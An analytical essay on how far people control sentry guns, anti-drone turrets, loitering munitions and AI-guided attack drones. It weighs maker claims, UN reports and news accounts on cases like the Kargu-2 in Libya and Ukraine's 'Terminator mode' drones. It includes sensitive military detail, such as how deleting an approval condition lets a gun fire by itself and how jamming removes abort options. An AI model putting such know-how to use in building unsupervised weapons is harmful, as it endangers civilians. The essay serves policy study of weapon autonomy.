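A sentry gun is a machine gun on a motorised turret, with cameras and software that monitor a strip of ground and aim the gun at anyone who enters it. Its operator usually has plenty of time, unlike the crew of a ship under missile attack. Velez-Green (2015) reports in *The South Korean Sentry* that South Korea's SGR-A1 can detect people two miles away by day but can hit them only within 800 metres. Someone walking straight towards the gun at 5 km/h would take about 29 minutes to get from the edge of detection range to the edge of firing range. At night, when the detection range falls to one mile, the walk would take about ten minutes. Hills and trees would shorten both times. Even so, a border gun seldom has to fire before someone can look at the camera image, so whether a person approves the shot is mostly up to the maker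 and the army.

### How the gun works

SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) identified only three models of sentry gun: South Korea's SGR-A1 and Super aEgis II, and Israel's Sentry Tech. All three find people with daylight and infrared cameras. Their software recognises a person mainly by heat and movement, so it cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. On the SGR-A1, a separate tracking unit with a laser rangefinder follows the intruder while the surveillance cameras keep searching.

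The operator then challenges the intruder by giving a warning through a loudspeaker and waiting for a reaction. Some guns use a recorded or synthetic voice for the warning. The SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender. A spoken answer also gives the operator information that the software's label does not contain. An operator watching a truck through a drone's camera gets no such answer.

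A sentry gun needs no new hardware to fire by itself. Its motors already aim on a computer's instructions and, as on any remotely operated gun, electronics carry the operator's command from a button to the firing mechanism. In a simplified version, the program might fire only if the tracked person is inside the zone, has heard a warning, and has not surrendered, and the operator has approved. If a programmer deletes the last condition, the gun fires without approval once the other three are met. Replacing that condition with "the operator has not cancelled within ten seconds" gives the operator a veto instead.

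A manufacturer can make the requirement for human approval much harder to turn off by wiring the operator's switch into the firing circuit, so that no current reaches the gun until a person closes the switch. But a button that only sends a signal to the software can look the same on the console.

### The SGR-A1

South Korea unveiled the SGR-A1 in 2006. Samsung Techwin, now Hanwha Aerospace, led its development. In The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border*, the Commerce Ministry describes a robot that can raise an alarm and shoot, with either rubber bullets or a machine gun, when it detects suspicious movement. This could mean that the gun fires automatically or that a soldier fires it after hearing the alarm. The commerce minister said the robot could replace soldiers in front-line units, but a remotely operated gun would also do that. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung to provide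 killer-robots to watch Korean DMZ*, another early report, describes the gun as an early warning system that alerts human operators to movement.

Samsung's statements began to appear in 2007, and Velez-Green sets out the main ones. Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that the final decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes this to imply that the robot is able to decide, but Yoo could equally have been explaining why his team built one that cannot. *Popular Science* reported the same year that, according to Samsung, a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. It is unclear from this report whether the key physically breaks the firing circuit, which would be strong evidence of human control, or only changes a software setting, which would be much weaker evidence.

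The South Korean army had practical reasons to keep people involved. According to StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008), a year-long trial of sensors and armed robots ended in autumn 2007, and the army then halted its plans to replace human guards because the sensors could not reliably detect people crossing. StrategyPage is a weaker source than SIPRI, but if the report is right, automatic fire would have been of little use even if the software allowed it.

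A 2008 report from California Polytechnic State University, written for the US Office of Naval Research, said the SGR-A1 sentry gun had an autonomous function. Velez-Green lists several news outlets and a prominent roboticist that made the same claim. He treats their agreement as confirmation, but his essay cites no demonstration of the gun firing on its own. Some of these accounts may only repeat others.

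The clearest denial came in 2010, when the army was testing the guns near the border. Huh Kwang-hak, a Samsung Techwin spokesman, said they "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". Unlike Yoo's remark, this is a claim about what the guns can do. The opening of a *Stars and Stripes* report from that July, copied to an internet forum in *Machine-gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ* (Summer Wine, 2010), also says that people in a nearby command centre operated the guns remotely. Officials refused to say how many guns there were or where they stood.

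Army Technology, drawing on South Korea's Yonhap news agency, reports that the gun could receive an order to fire if the operator failed to identify the intruder through its audio or video link. In most places, failing to identify someone would be a reason to hold fire. Velez-Green says the rule was different here because Samsung programmed the gun to treat any human in the demilitarised zone (DMZ) as an enemy, since civilians cannot normally get in. Under such a rule, a person might approve every shot without having to establish that the target was a soldier.

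Later sources mostly support Samsung's account. Human Rights Watch (2012), which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, called the gun a "precursor to a fully autonomous weapon" in a photo caption and said it could fire "if a human grants the command". Calling the gun fully autonomous would have helped the campaign, so the caption deserves some weight, although its writer may have relied on Samsung. SIPRI says the SGR-A1 reportedly could only alert an operator, who then took control, and that each gun needed at least an operator and a commander.

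*SGR series*, a Samsung Techwin sales brochure that was online by 2015, advertises automatic selection of "prioritized targets". The phrase describes the tracking camera, but a reader could easily misunderstand it because it sounds like the American definition of an autonomous weapon. The gun is an optional extra, and the brochure says that "the operator can provide suppression" while a response team is on its way. Samsung offered the series for airports, power plants and historic sites as well as borders, and treating every human as an enemy would make no sense in most of those places.

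The SGR-A1 probably required a person to fire it, at least as the army used it. Statements from 2007 onwards consistently support this, but most trace back to the company or the army, and none came with a circuit diagram, a software manual or the results of a test showing that the gun would not fire without approval. Velez-Green also argues that neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to an automatic mode, given the bad press about killer robots. That is a good reason to discount the denials, but it isn't evidence that the mode existed, since a company whose gun had no such mode would also have denied it.

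Claims about mode and event are harder to check, because the published accounts do not include the army's orders, its console settings or a record of the gun firing at anyone. The accounts also disagree about where the gun stood. SIPRI says that South Korea never fielded these guns in the DMZ, because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons there, and that the SGR-A1 had left service by 2017. Security Informed relays Samsung's statement that it had successfully deployed the guns "along" the zone. Both accounts might be true if the guns stood just outside the zone, but Army Technology's source, a military official, placed the 2010 trial at a guard post in the zone's central sector.

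### The Super aEgis II

The South Korean company DoDaam, which makes the Super aEgis II, has itself described the gun's automatic mode. According to DoDaam's account to the BBC in July 2015, relayed by SIPRI, the company originally designed the gun to carry out every step by itself, including questioning and warning intruders through a speech interface. Prospective customers worried that it might make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DoDaam revised it to offer three modes. In one, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun's ability to fire and then give a manual command to shoot. In another, the gun acts unless a supervising operator overrides it. In the third, it operates with nobody supervising it in real time.

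Asian Scientist's *Hello, World! Meet 10 Made-In-Asia Robots* (2017) mentions the password but not the manual command. It says engineers added the password to ease fears that the machine would attack without warning. But a password shows only that somebody armed the gun, perhaps hours before anyone appeared on the screen, while the manual command amounts to consent to a particular attack.

DoDaam's account is good evidence of what the gun can do. A seller may exaggerate autonomy, but DoDaam also reported that its customers did not trust the feature. Human approval was added to a gun that already worked without it. If customers could have approval added, a later customer could presumably ask for a version without it or choose another mode from the menu.

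An army might well want to remove the requirement for human approval. Velez-Green argues that a gun subject only to a veto would defend the Korean border better, since attackers arriving in waves or at several points could overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot, and a sniper could escape during the delay. The half-hour walk is irrelevant in these cases. He concedes that an operator would probably not foresee a wrongful shooting in time to prevent it, and could only disable the gun before it shot more people. His "human on the loop" is therefore closer to what the Pentagon calls operator supervision than to a veto over each attack.

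SIPRI reports that lawyers also disagree about whether the unsupervised mode is lawful. Some consider it necessarily unlawful because the gun cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers or judge whether an attack is proportionate. Others think it could be lawful in an area where nobody expects civilians. On that view, the important human decision is where to put the gun, which is made before any intruder appears. DoDaam was reportedly working on software to tell friend from foe by uniform, but this would do little to protect civilians without uniforms.

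The company also said that all current users had set the gun to require approval. This claim is about mode, and it is much less secure. DoDaam had an interest in making it, customers controlled the settings, and it covers only those who were using the gun in 2015. SIPRI names Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as reported buyers, which used the gun to protect air bases and other important sites. Only these buyers could confirm which setting they used.

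Reports about the Korean DMZ give some indication of how sentry guns are used. StrategyPage (2011) says that human operators control whether the turrets there can fire. StrategyPage (2020) says that a Super aEgis II in the DMZ can fire automatically, but that operators more often fire it remotely. It also says that one failed to fire when ordered during an exchange of machine-gun fire in May 2020. The order suggests that the crew was operating the gun remotely. But SIPRI's account places no Super aEgis II guns in the DMZ, and StrategyPage may have misidentified the model.

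### Sentry Tech on the Gaza border

Two 2007 news reports on Israel's border guns had headlines that suggested automatic weapons, but both articles described a person authorising fire. JTA's *Israel developing auto Gaza defenses* (June 2007) opened with automatic sensors "that would shoot anything" entering a stretch of the border. Two sentences later, it said that a remote operator could authorise the destruction of whatever the sensors detected. Its source was *Defense News*, where *Israel Wants Robotic Guns, Missiles To Guard Gaza Border* (Opall-Rome, 2007) described "automated kill zones" but also explained that operators would push a button to fire once somebody had verified and authorised the target. The Israeli company Rafael developed the system, called See-Shoot, and sold the gun as Sentry Tech.

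The talk of a future automatic mode comes largely from the same *Defense News* report. Israeli planners said they ultimately wanted a "closed-loop" system linking sensors to guns. They explained that all the parts would work together on one network, which an operator could still control, but some readers understood the phrase to mean removing people altogether. A commanding officer would have to approve each shot until senior officers trusted the sensors and the young soldiers at the screens had enough training. Training those soldiers would make little sense if the plan was to replace them, so the officer's approval may have been the temporary safeguard, while the soldier would still have to press the button.

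Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza* says that the guns still require a human to activate and fire them, but adds "for now". Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* later described the system as operational, with observers activating it from a command centre. In 2017, SIPRI still classed Sentry Tech as a gun that alerts an operator and then hands them control.

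Descriptions of the deployed system over a decade agree that a person fires the gun. They are fairly good evidence of normal procedure but weaker evidence of what the system can do, because a network that already passes a target's position from sensor to gun lacks only the command to shoot. From the start, the officer's approval was required by orders, and the army could withdraw that requirement without modifying the gun.

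### Turrets against drones

Most of the new turrets of 2026 are for shooting down drones. Operators have far less time to respond to a drone than to a person on foot. In July the US Marine Corps chose the Bullfrog M240, a machine-gun turret from the American company Allen Control Systems, for its mobile air defence vehicles, under an initial prototype contract worth $6.2 million. According to TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026), the software detects, identifies and tracks targets before showing them to an operator, and the company says the operator must give the command to fire.

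This claim describes how the product works. American policy does not explain it, because the Pentagon's Directive does not require a person to approve each engagement. If the Marines wanted a mode without approval, they would need a different version of the software and possibly a senior review. TechSpot writes that a person authorises "each shot", but the gun fires up to 850 rounds a minute, or about 14 a second, so one approval presumably covers a burst. TechSpot also doubts that the final press means much when software has chosen and recommended the target. How much it means depends on what the operator can see. An operator can fairly easily check a drone against an empty sky but not a person on the ground, and the company's footage shows the turret switching from aerial to ground targets.

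Other announcements are less clear about the operator's role. *Beretta's New Counter-Drone System Packs Eight Benelli M4 Shotguns* (Newdick, 2026) describes the Italian LIVET turret as combining AI-driven tracking with "remote weapon operation", which implies an operator but doesn't rule out an automatic mode. Software can also upgrade more ordinary weapons. *US Army tests fire control software that helps moving vehicles kill drones* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the Army has successfully tested a program that helps vehicle-mounted weapons hit drones while both vehicle and drone are moving. Better aiming doesn't remove the operator, but it does remove one practical reason for having one.

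Ukraine has publicly gone furthest with these guns. The New Voice of Ukraine's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) reports more than a dozen AI-driven gun turrets near Kyiv. In Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones*, the air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat says that they have shot down jet-powered drones in combat, which he had doubted they could do. He credits machine vision, which detects and tracks targets automatically and reduces the scope for human error. He describes actual events, but only the hits, and does not specify who or what fires. That may matter little for an unmanned drone over open country, but it would matter if the software mistook a crewed aircraft for a drone. A drone flying at 500 km/h straight towards a gun with Bullfrog's 800-metre range would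 cover that distance in under six seconds. If the target were already on the screen, a soldier could press a button in that time but could do little to check what it was.

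## Loitering munitions: approval and abort over a radio link

The crew of an anti-drone turret can sit close to their gun but may have only seconds to act. Operators of loitering munitions usually have more time, because the weapon can circle for half an hour or more while they study a target. But the weapon may be many kilometres away, so everything they see and order depends on the data link, the radio connection that carries video to them and commands to the weapon.

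### From launch to impact

The product description of Harop, a 135 kg munition from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), gives the usual sequence. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) quotes it along with other makers' descriptions. Harop flies by itself to a holding area and waits. The operator directs it towards the target area, picks a target in the video and orders the attack. The munition then tracks the target and dives. This onboard steering in the last part of a flight, after a person or machine has locked a target, is called terminal guidance. If the weapon has an abort function, the operator can watch the dive and order the munition to break off.

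A delayed link shortens the time an operator has to abort. Suppose that the Plover, the invented munition from earlier sections, starts its dive 600 metres from a truck at 40 metres per second, so it would hit 15 seconds later. To miss the truck, it must start pulling out at least 100 metres, or 2.5 seconds, before impact. As before, the link adds a one-second delay each way. If a child steps out from behind the truck five seconds before impact, the operator sees the child four seconds before impact and has half a second to send the abort. If the child appears four seconds before impact, nobody can stop the attack. An abort function is therefore least useful against surprises at the very end of the dive, which a careful look before approval cannot rule out.

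The effect of jamming depends on when it starts. If the link fails while the Plover is still waiting for consent, its program determines whether it keeps circling, flies home or destroys itself. If the link fails after the operator has locked the truck, the onboard tracker can continue without it, because it follows the truck using the munition's own camera. The operator consented to the attack but can no longer abort it. A jammer is often near whatever it protects, so a munition may well lose its link during its dive.

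Makers deal with jamming in several ways, which affect the operator differently. STM, a Turkish state-owned company, has put a fibre-optic cable on a small attack drone, the KarguFPV, to keep the operator connected without radio. Wahid Nawabi, the head of the American company AeroVironment, has suggested that a future munition could find a target by itself, with the operator only confirming it in a brief burst of communication. Some drones finish the attack after losing the link.

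### Harpy and Harop

IAI began developing the Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air defence radars. It has no camera. Before launch, the crew chooses an area and a set of radio frequencies. The Harpy flies to the area and can circle for hours, searching for a radar on one of those frequencies. When it detects one, it dives onto the source without further human approval. IAI calls it a "Fire and Forget autonomous weapon", and it clearly meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system.

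The enemy triggers the Harpy's abort function by switching off the targeted radar, which makes the munition break off its attack and go back to circling. IAI later developed a data link for designating targets remotely, so some versions may give the operator a larger role. A radar signal is easier to recognise than a soldier, and few civilians have any reason to operate an air defence radar. But without a camera, the weapon cannot show the operator who is standing beside the radar.

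IAI sells Harop as a weapon with a person in the loop and an abort function, but some analysts say it can home in on radars without human intervention. They may have confused it with its predecessor, Harpy, since the catalogue lists cameras as Harop's only sensors and Harop is also called Harpy 2. If the analysts are right, IAI's description omits this autonomous mode.

A newer model, the Mini Harpy, has both a radar seeker and a camera. It can reportedly attack a transmitting radar fully autonomously, or other targets under an operator's guidance. The radar seeker can also point the camera at what it has found, so the operator can inspect the target and approve the attack. IAI's promise of control "up to the last moment" applies only to the mode with a person in the loop.

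### Switchblade, KUB and Lancet

AeroVironment makes more specific claims about human control than most companies. Its Switchblade 300 is a small munition for use mainly against people and unprotected weapons. According to company officials, an operator must approve a particular target by designating it on the screen and arming the munition. The Switchblade then follows the target, even if it moves, and steers itself into it. AeroVironment also advertises an abort function, which lets the operator withdraw approval if, for example, a civilian enters the area. But a buyer cannot tell from the word "abort" how late in the dive the command still works, or how often it gets through jamming.

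Nawabi has also said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today", as Bode and Watts report in an article for the International Committee of the Red Cross. He was describing what the company could build, not admitting that the Switchblade has a hidden autonomous mode. Still, his statement suggests that the company requires approval by choice and not because of a technical limit.

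The Russian company ZALA Aero, part of the Kalashnikov group, puts more stress on autonomy and advertises the Lancet-3 as "capable of autonomously locating and striking a given target". The "given target" could be one vehicle that an operator has picked out or a type of vehicle that somebody has programmed the munition to look for. A spokesperson for Rostec, the parent company, called the weapon "highly autonomous" in 2022. But the Lancet also sends live video, and its operator can inspect a target before the strike or steer the munition by hand. Russian sellers seem to expect autonomy to impress their audience, so their wording is weak evidence that Lancets attack without approval.

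ZALA's smaller KUB attacks coordinates that someone enters by hand, or works from an image supplied by a "target guidance payload". Some analysts think an operator can load pictures of a target, such as an Abrams tank, and leave the KUB to search for a match. Watts and Bode consider both methods consistent with a person in the loop. That is reasonable for coordinates, and for an image search if the operator approves each match. If loading the picture is the operator's last act, the KUB selects its own target and would be autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Many articles also say the KUB uses artificial intelligence to recognise targets. The claim appears to come from a 2019 ZALA advertisement for recognition software, and the accompanying fact sheet does not mention using it on the KUB.

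### Present practice and latent capability

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) analyses a catalogue of 24 loitering munitions, which at least 16 states had acquired. Makers advertise most of them as having a person in the loop, and most as having an abort function. All 24 appear to have some automatic navigation. At least eight, including the Kargu-2, the KUB and both Switchblade models, are claimed to have software that recognises targets or objects.

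Bode and Watts conclude that most of the makers clearly require a person to inspect and approve each target, but that the munitions also seem to have a latent capability to attack on their own, from identifying and selecting a target to tracking and striking it. They cannot tell whether anyone uses this capability, and they consider it unclear whether armies have used even weapons such as the Harpy in an autonomous mode.

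The first finding is stronger evidence of how makers advertised these weapons than of how people use them. It shows that makers believed in 2023 that buyers or the public wanted human approval. The second finding may be too broad. A weapon with software that labels a truck and software that steers into it is autonomous only if it can go from labelling to steering without a person. Bode and Watts themselves quote the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who said that the "autonomous" features of loitering munitions often amount to flight corrections on the way to a target chosen by a person. On many of these weapons, though, a small software change might be enough to add the missing step.

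### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known dispute over whether anyone has used such a capability concerns STM's Kargu-2, a 7 kg quadcopter that carries a warhead and can fly for about 30 minutes. Before 2021, STM advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", real-time image processing and deep learning. A promotional video from April 2018 described the ability to "autonomously fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates". A person normally supplies the coordinates, so this phrase alone describes something close to an ordinary guided missile. The video also showed software detecting a parked pick-up truck, which the drone then struck, but viewers cannot tell whether the software or a person decided on the strike.

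The accusation rests on two sentences in a report of more than 500 pages by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo. The panel was explaining how Turkish weapons had helped the government in Tripoli defeat the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. It wrote that after the government began an offensive on 27 March 2020, armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

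The passage does not specify when or where a Kargu-2 attacked, or how many times. Later accounts often date the attack to March 2020, but March is when the offensive began. The panel recorded 27 May as the date it identified the transfer of Kargu-2s to Libya, though some may have arrived earlier. The word "or" leaves open whether ordinary armed drones hit the convoys, and "remotely engaged" could describe an attack by an operator at a screen. A single footnote covers the panel's whole discussion of how the war changed. It lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, two policy papers, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary, but does not link any of them to the claim about programming.

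The panel also listed a Harpy among the transfers to the government's side. A Harpy needs no data link to attack, so the sentence about programming could be true of the Harpy but not of the Kargu-2.

The panel also did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed or injured anyone. Its phrase "significant casualties" refers to heavy losses of Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems, though Bode and Watts take it as a hint of human harm.

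STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied the accusation in June 2021, saying that the drone could not select a target and attack unless an operator pushed a button. According to the EurAsian Times, which relayed an interview with Nikkei Asia, he also said the operator could cancel at any time before the attack. Güleryüz also said that the software distinguished between people, animals and vehicles. In July, STM stated in a press release that the drone's autonomy was for "navigational purposes only", which is hard to reconcile with his description of the software. The company also left the autonomous mode out of its newer brochures. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed the wording but not the drone.

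İsmail Demir, then the head of Turkey's defence industry agency, says in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that the armed forces have a clear procedure for the final order and never attack a target that they have not fully identified. But he also says, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field." Güleryüz had denied that the drone could attack without approval, whereas Demir argued only that Turkey's rules prevented it. Demir's concession deserves more weight than either denial because it went against his interest.

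Only one denial comes close to describing actual attacks. In Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021), unnamed Turkish military sources confirm that Kargu-2s were used in Libya several times. They say that the drones flew to the target areas by themselves and that operators on the ground then decided whether to strike. The admission that the weapon was used in a country under an arms embargo is credible because it was awkward for Turkey, but the claim about operators suited Turkey, and anonymous sources cannot easily be held to it.

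### From "could" to "did"

Many readers thought the panel had reported the first attack on people by an autonomous weapon. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, treats the attack as a specific strike by Kargu-2s on a retreating column. Even Bode and Watts, who point out in their long study that the panel never specified which mode the drones were in, write in their shorter article that the panel had argued that the Kargu-2 attacked militias autonomously.

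Getting from STM's advertising to such an attack takes five premises:

1. *The Kargu-2 had a mode in which it could choose and attack a target without approval.* This is plausible, given the old advertising and Demir's remark. But STM denies it, and "autonomous" may have meant only that the drone flew itself to a set of coordinates.
2. *Kargu-2s took part in the fighting in Libya.* The panel and the Turkish military sources agree on this, which makes it the best-supported premise.
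3. *The ones in Libya had that mode available.* The panel's word "programmed" implies as much, but the panel did not identify the evidence for it.
4. *A crew selected that mode for a particular flight.* The panel described no individual flight.
5. *On that flight, the drone attacked a target that nobody had approved.* The panel offered no log, video or witness account of this.

The phrase "without requiring data connectivity" does little to support the last two premises, because it describes what the weapon needs. A munition that can attack without a link may still have a working one, over which an operator approves the target. A munition also attacks without connectivity if its link fails after an operator has locked a target. The word "find" suggests that the panel had a more autonomous weapon in mind, but the panel was still describing a capability.

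An autonomous attack in Libya therefore remains possible but unproven. The denials are no better supported, since they also came without logs or video. Examining a captured Kargu-2 might settle the first premise and perhaps the third. It might not settle the rest, because lethal autonomy is sometimes "just a setting" on a weapon that people otherwise operate remotely (Kallenborn 2025, *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*).

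STM has since gone back to advertising autonomy. In July 2025, it released a video of six Kargus attacking a mock vehicle and a group of mock soldiers, and said that each drone could make its own decisions without a central command unit (STM, 2025). STM's *Swarm UAVs Score Direct Hits in Live Ammunition Test* (2026) describes 20 Kargus that split into groups, took up three targets and attacked on "a single operator command". STM also says there that the drones can carry out coordinated attacks "autonomously". A person evidently approved the attack in the test, but one command released 20 munitions. These announcements are not evidence about the drones of 2020, but they show that STM was publicly cautious about the word "autonomous" for only a few years.

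### How much the operator can see

The strongest argument for these weapons compares them with what an army would otherwise fire. An artillery crew usually aims at coordinates and cannot call back a shell. A Switchblade operator can watch the target almost until impact and break off if a civilian walks into view. An unsure operator can let the munition circle and look again. The warheads are also often small, about 3 kg on the Lancet-3, so a hit on the right target should do less damage around it than a heavy shell would. If the video is clear and the link holds, approval is a real decision and the abort function can save lives.

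The comparison with artillery is fair when the army would otherwise have shelled the same target. It is less reassuring when the army would have held its fire because artillery was too imprecise. That is more likely in populated areas, and according to Bode and Watts, makers advertise 18 of the 24 munitions for use there.

The argument also depends on what the video shows. Suppose the Plover's camera produces a picture 640 pixels wide with a 30-degree field of view. At a distance of one kilometre the picture covers about 536 metres, or 84 centimetres per pixel, so a person half a metre wide fills less than one pixel. At 200 metres the same person is three pixels wide, but the Plover is then five seconds from impact and, with the delays described earlier, the operator has half a second to react. A zoom lens shows more detail from farther away, but it hides whatever is just outside the frame.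 The operator can also fly the Plover closer before approving, if the enemy's air defences allow it.

Bode and Watts also worry that operators may not know enough about a situation to doubt a target suggested by the machine. Even sharp video leaves out a great deal. In 2016, according to a spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry, Azerbaijan used a Harop against a bus carrying Armenian military volunteers and killed seven people. A bus has no radar for the Harop to home in on, so an operator probably chose it from the video. But a camera above a moving bus would hardly show whether the passengers were volunteers or commuters.

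The brief transmission that Nawabi proposed would give the operator even less information. It might carry a single still picture, chosen by the same software that had already picked the target. The operator could refuse the strike, but could not watch for another minute to see whether the people in the picture were carrying weapons or groceries.

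## Drones that finish the attack after the radio link is gone

Most attack drones in Ukraine are far cheaper than a Harop or a Switchblade, and jamming often cuts their radio links before they reach their targets. Developers have added small onboard computers that can steer a drone, and sometimes choose its target, after the pilot loses contact. Sellers and journalists tend to call all of these drones "AI-guided", a label that covers at least three designs, each leaving very different decisions to people.

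### Three designs behind one label

| Design | What a person approves | When nobody can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-on | An attack on one object that the pilot has seen | When the link fails, or the drone is too close to turn away |
| Target-search | A search of an area, usually for certain types of target | When the link fails or the pilot hands over control, often before any target is in view |
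| Attack-on-sight | Attacks on anything the software recognises in an area | At launch, if the drone has no link |

A lock-on drone has ordinary terminal guidance. If a pilot locks one on to a truck 500 metres away and the link drops just afterwards, a drone flying at 25 metres per second will spend the last 20 seconds of the attack with nobody able to stop it. The pilot still chose the truck, although the drone may not hit it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris.

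In a target-search drone, software chooses the object to attack. A pilot identified as Mex comes close to describing one in The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*. He says he can set a rough waypoint several kilometres away and the system will home in once its camera has found the target. If the link still works then, the software could prompt him to confirm the target before the drone dives, so he would have approved that specific object. If the link has failed, he has approved only a place and perhaps a type of vehicle.

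An attack-on-sight drone is less restricted, because nobody has limited its targets beyond what its software can recognise. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a lock-on drone is semi-autonomous, and the other two designs are autonomous weapon systems unless an operator selects the particular target.

One drone can fit more than one row of the table. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian brigade uses an American-backed drone called the Bumblebee that can pick out a target, lock on and hit it with or without a pilot.

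### How common terminal guidance has become

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had yet used AI-guided drones at scale. The month before, a Ukrainian manufacturer had called the technology "raw". He said that terminal guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but frontline quadcopters had trouble following moving targets and could not recognise a target from 500 metres.

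*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a 2026 trial of drones from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six companies passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

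This is good evidence of progress, but the pass mark was modest. A drone that hits half the time would get at least two hits out of three in half of all such trials. The ministry mentions no civilian vehicles or decoys on the course, so the trial showed that the drones could hit a vehicle, but not that they could tell which vehicle to hit.

The ministry also says there that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the beginning of the year, but it gives no starting figure. Its counts of all successful drone strikes put an upper limit on how many could have used AI guidance. Ukraine counted 819,737 successful drone strikes in 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026). In 2026 the monthly total rose from about 105,800 in January to more than 200,000 in June, according to the ministry's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck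 more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026).

If AI-guided strikes grew tenfold while the total doubled, their share grew about fivefold. That could mean a rise from 1% in January to 5%, or from 15% to 75%. Terminal guidance has clearly spread, but the ministry's figures don't show whether it was used in a small minority of strikes or in most of them.

A defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of these longer-range weapons in three months, and that most Hornet strikes used AI "guidance and targeting". The source did not explain how often "targeting" meant that the AI found the target, and how often it meant that the AI held a lock a pilot had set.

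### What the ministry says about who chooses

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has made at least two public claims about human control. The much stronger one, in *Smart weapons*, is that a human operator makes "the final decision on target selection and engagement". The same text explains that a drone can lock on to a target and continue after jamming cuts its link, which is consistent with the claim as long as the operator picked the target. The ministry's announcement of the seven-company trial says only that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike", which is arguably true even of someone who launches an attack-on-sight drone.

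The ministry's account of its mid-range drones does not fit the stronger claim well. In that account, which Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) summarises, an operator flies the drone to a chosen square on the map, then onboard systems take over navigation and targeting. They search for military equipment, mark a valid target and steer the dive. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that, at an air defence site, the software finds the launcher or radar and "automatically designates the target".

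Taken at face value, this describes a target-search drone. The ministry may have left out a step in which an operator confirms the marked target while the link still works. Or it may regard choosing the map square as choosing the target, which would make "target selection" mean very little. On the risk of error, the ministry says the software compares shape, surface and heat to tell real equipment from decoys. Russian crews have reportedly painted zebra stripes on vehicles to confuse the software, so at least some of them seem to think it identifies the targets.

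Accounts of Ukraine's formal rules differ, and none quotes the text. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* says ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages. It also says Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), an analysis by Gerald Mako, describes a ban on using AI in the final stage of interception. Read literally, that ban would outlaw the terminal guidance the ministry is buying. The rule more likely concerns who verifies the target, but its exact wording matters, as does whether it was already in force in 2024.

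### The ten drones near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar

In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told *New Scientist* that his drones had killed Russian soldiers with no human control. He was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London. He volunteered this claim, whereas STM had denied that its Kargu-2 could attack without approval.

SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) gives one of the fuller versions of Kokhanovskyy's story. In this version, a team launched ten quadcopters near the cities of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. The drones flew three to five kilometres in roughly ten minutes, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which onboard software searched for targets and attacked them. He said this was a single test and did not lead to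 wider use.

His description fits the attack-on-sight design. He said "there is no connection to the drone at all" and "everything it sees will be killed", remarks that Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) also reports. If he is right, people approved the area and the launch but could not change their minds once the drones took off.

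Nobody watched the attacks, because the drones sent no video. Afterwards, pilots flew other drones over the area and found what Kokhanovskyy called "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The team concluded that the autonomous drones had hit them.

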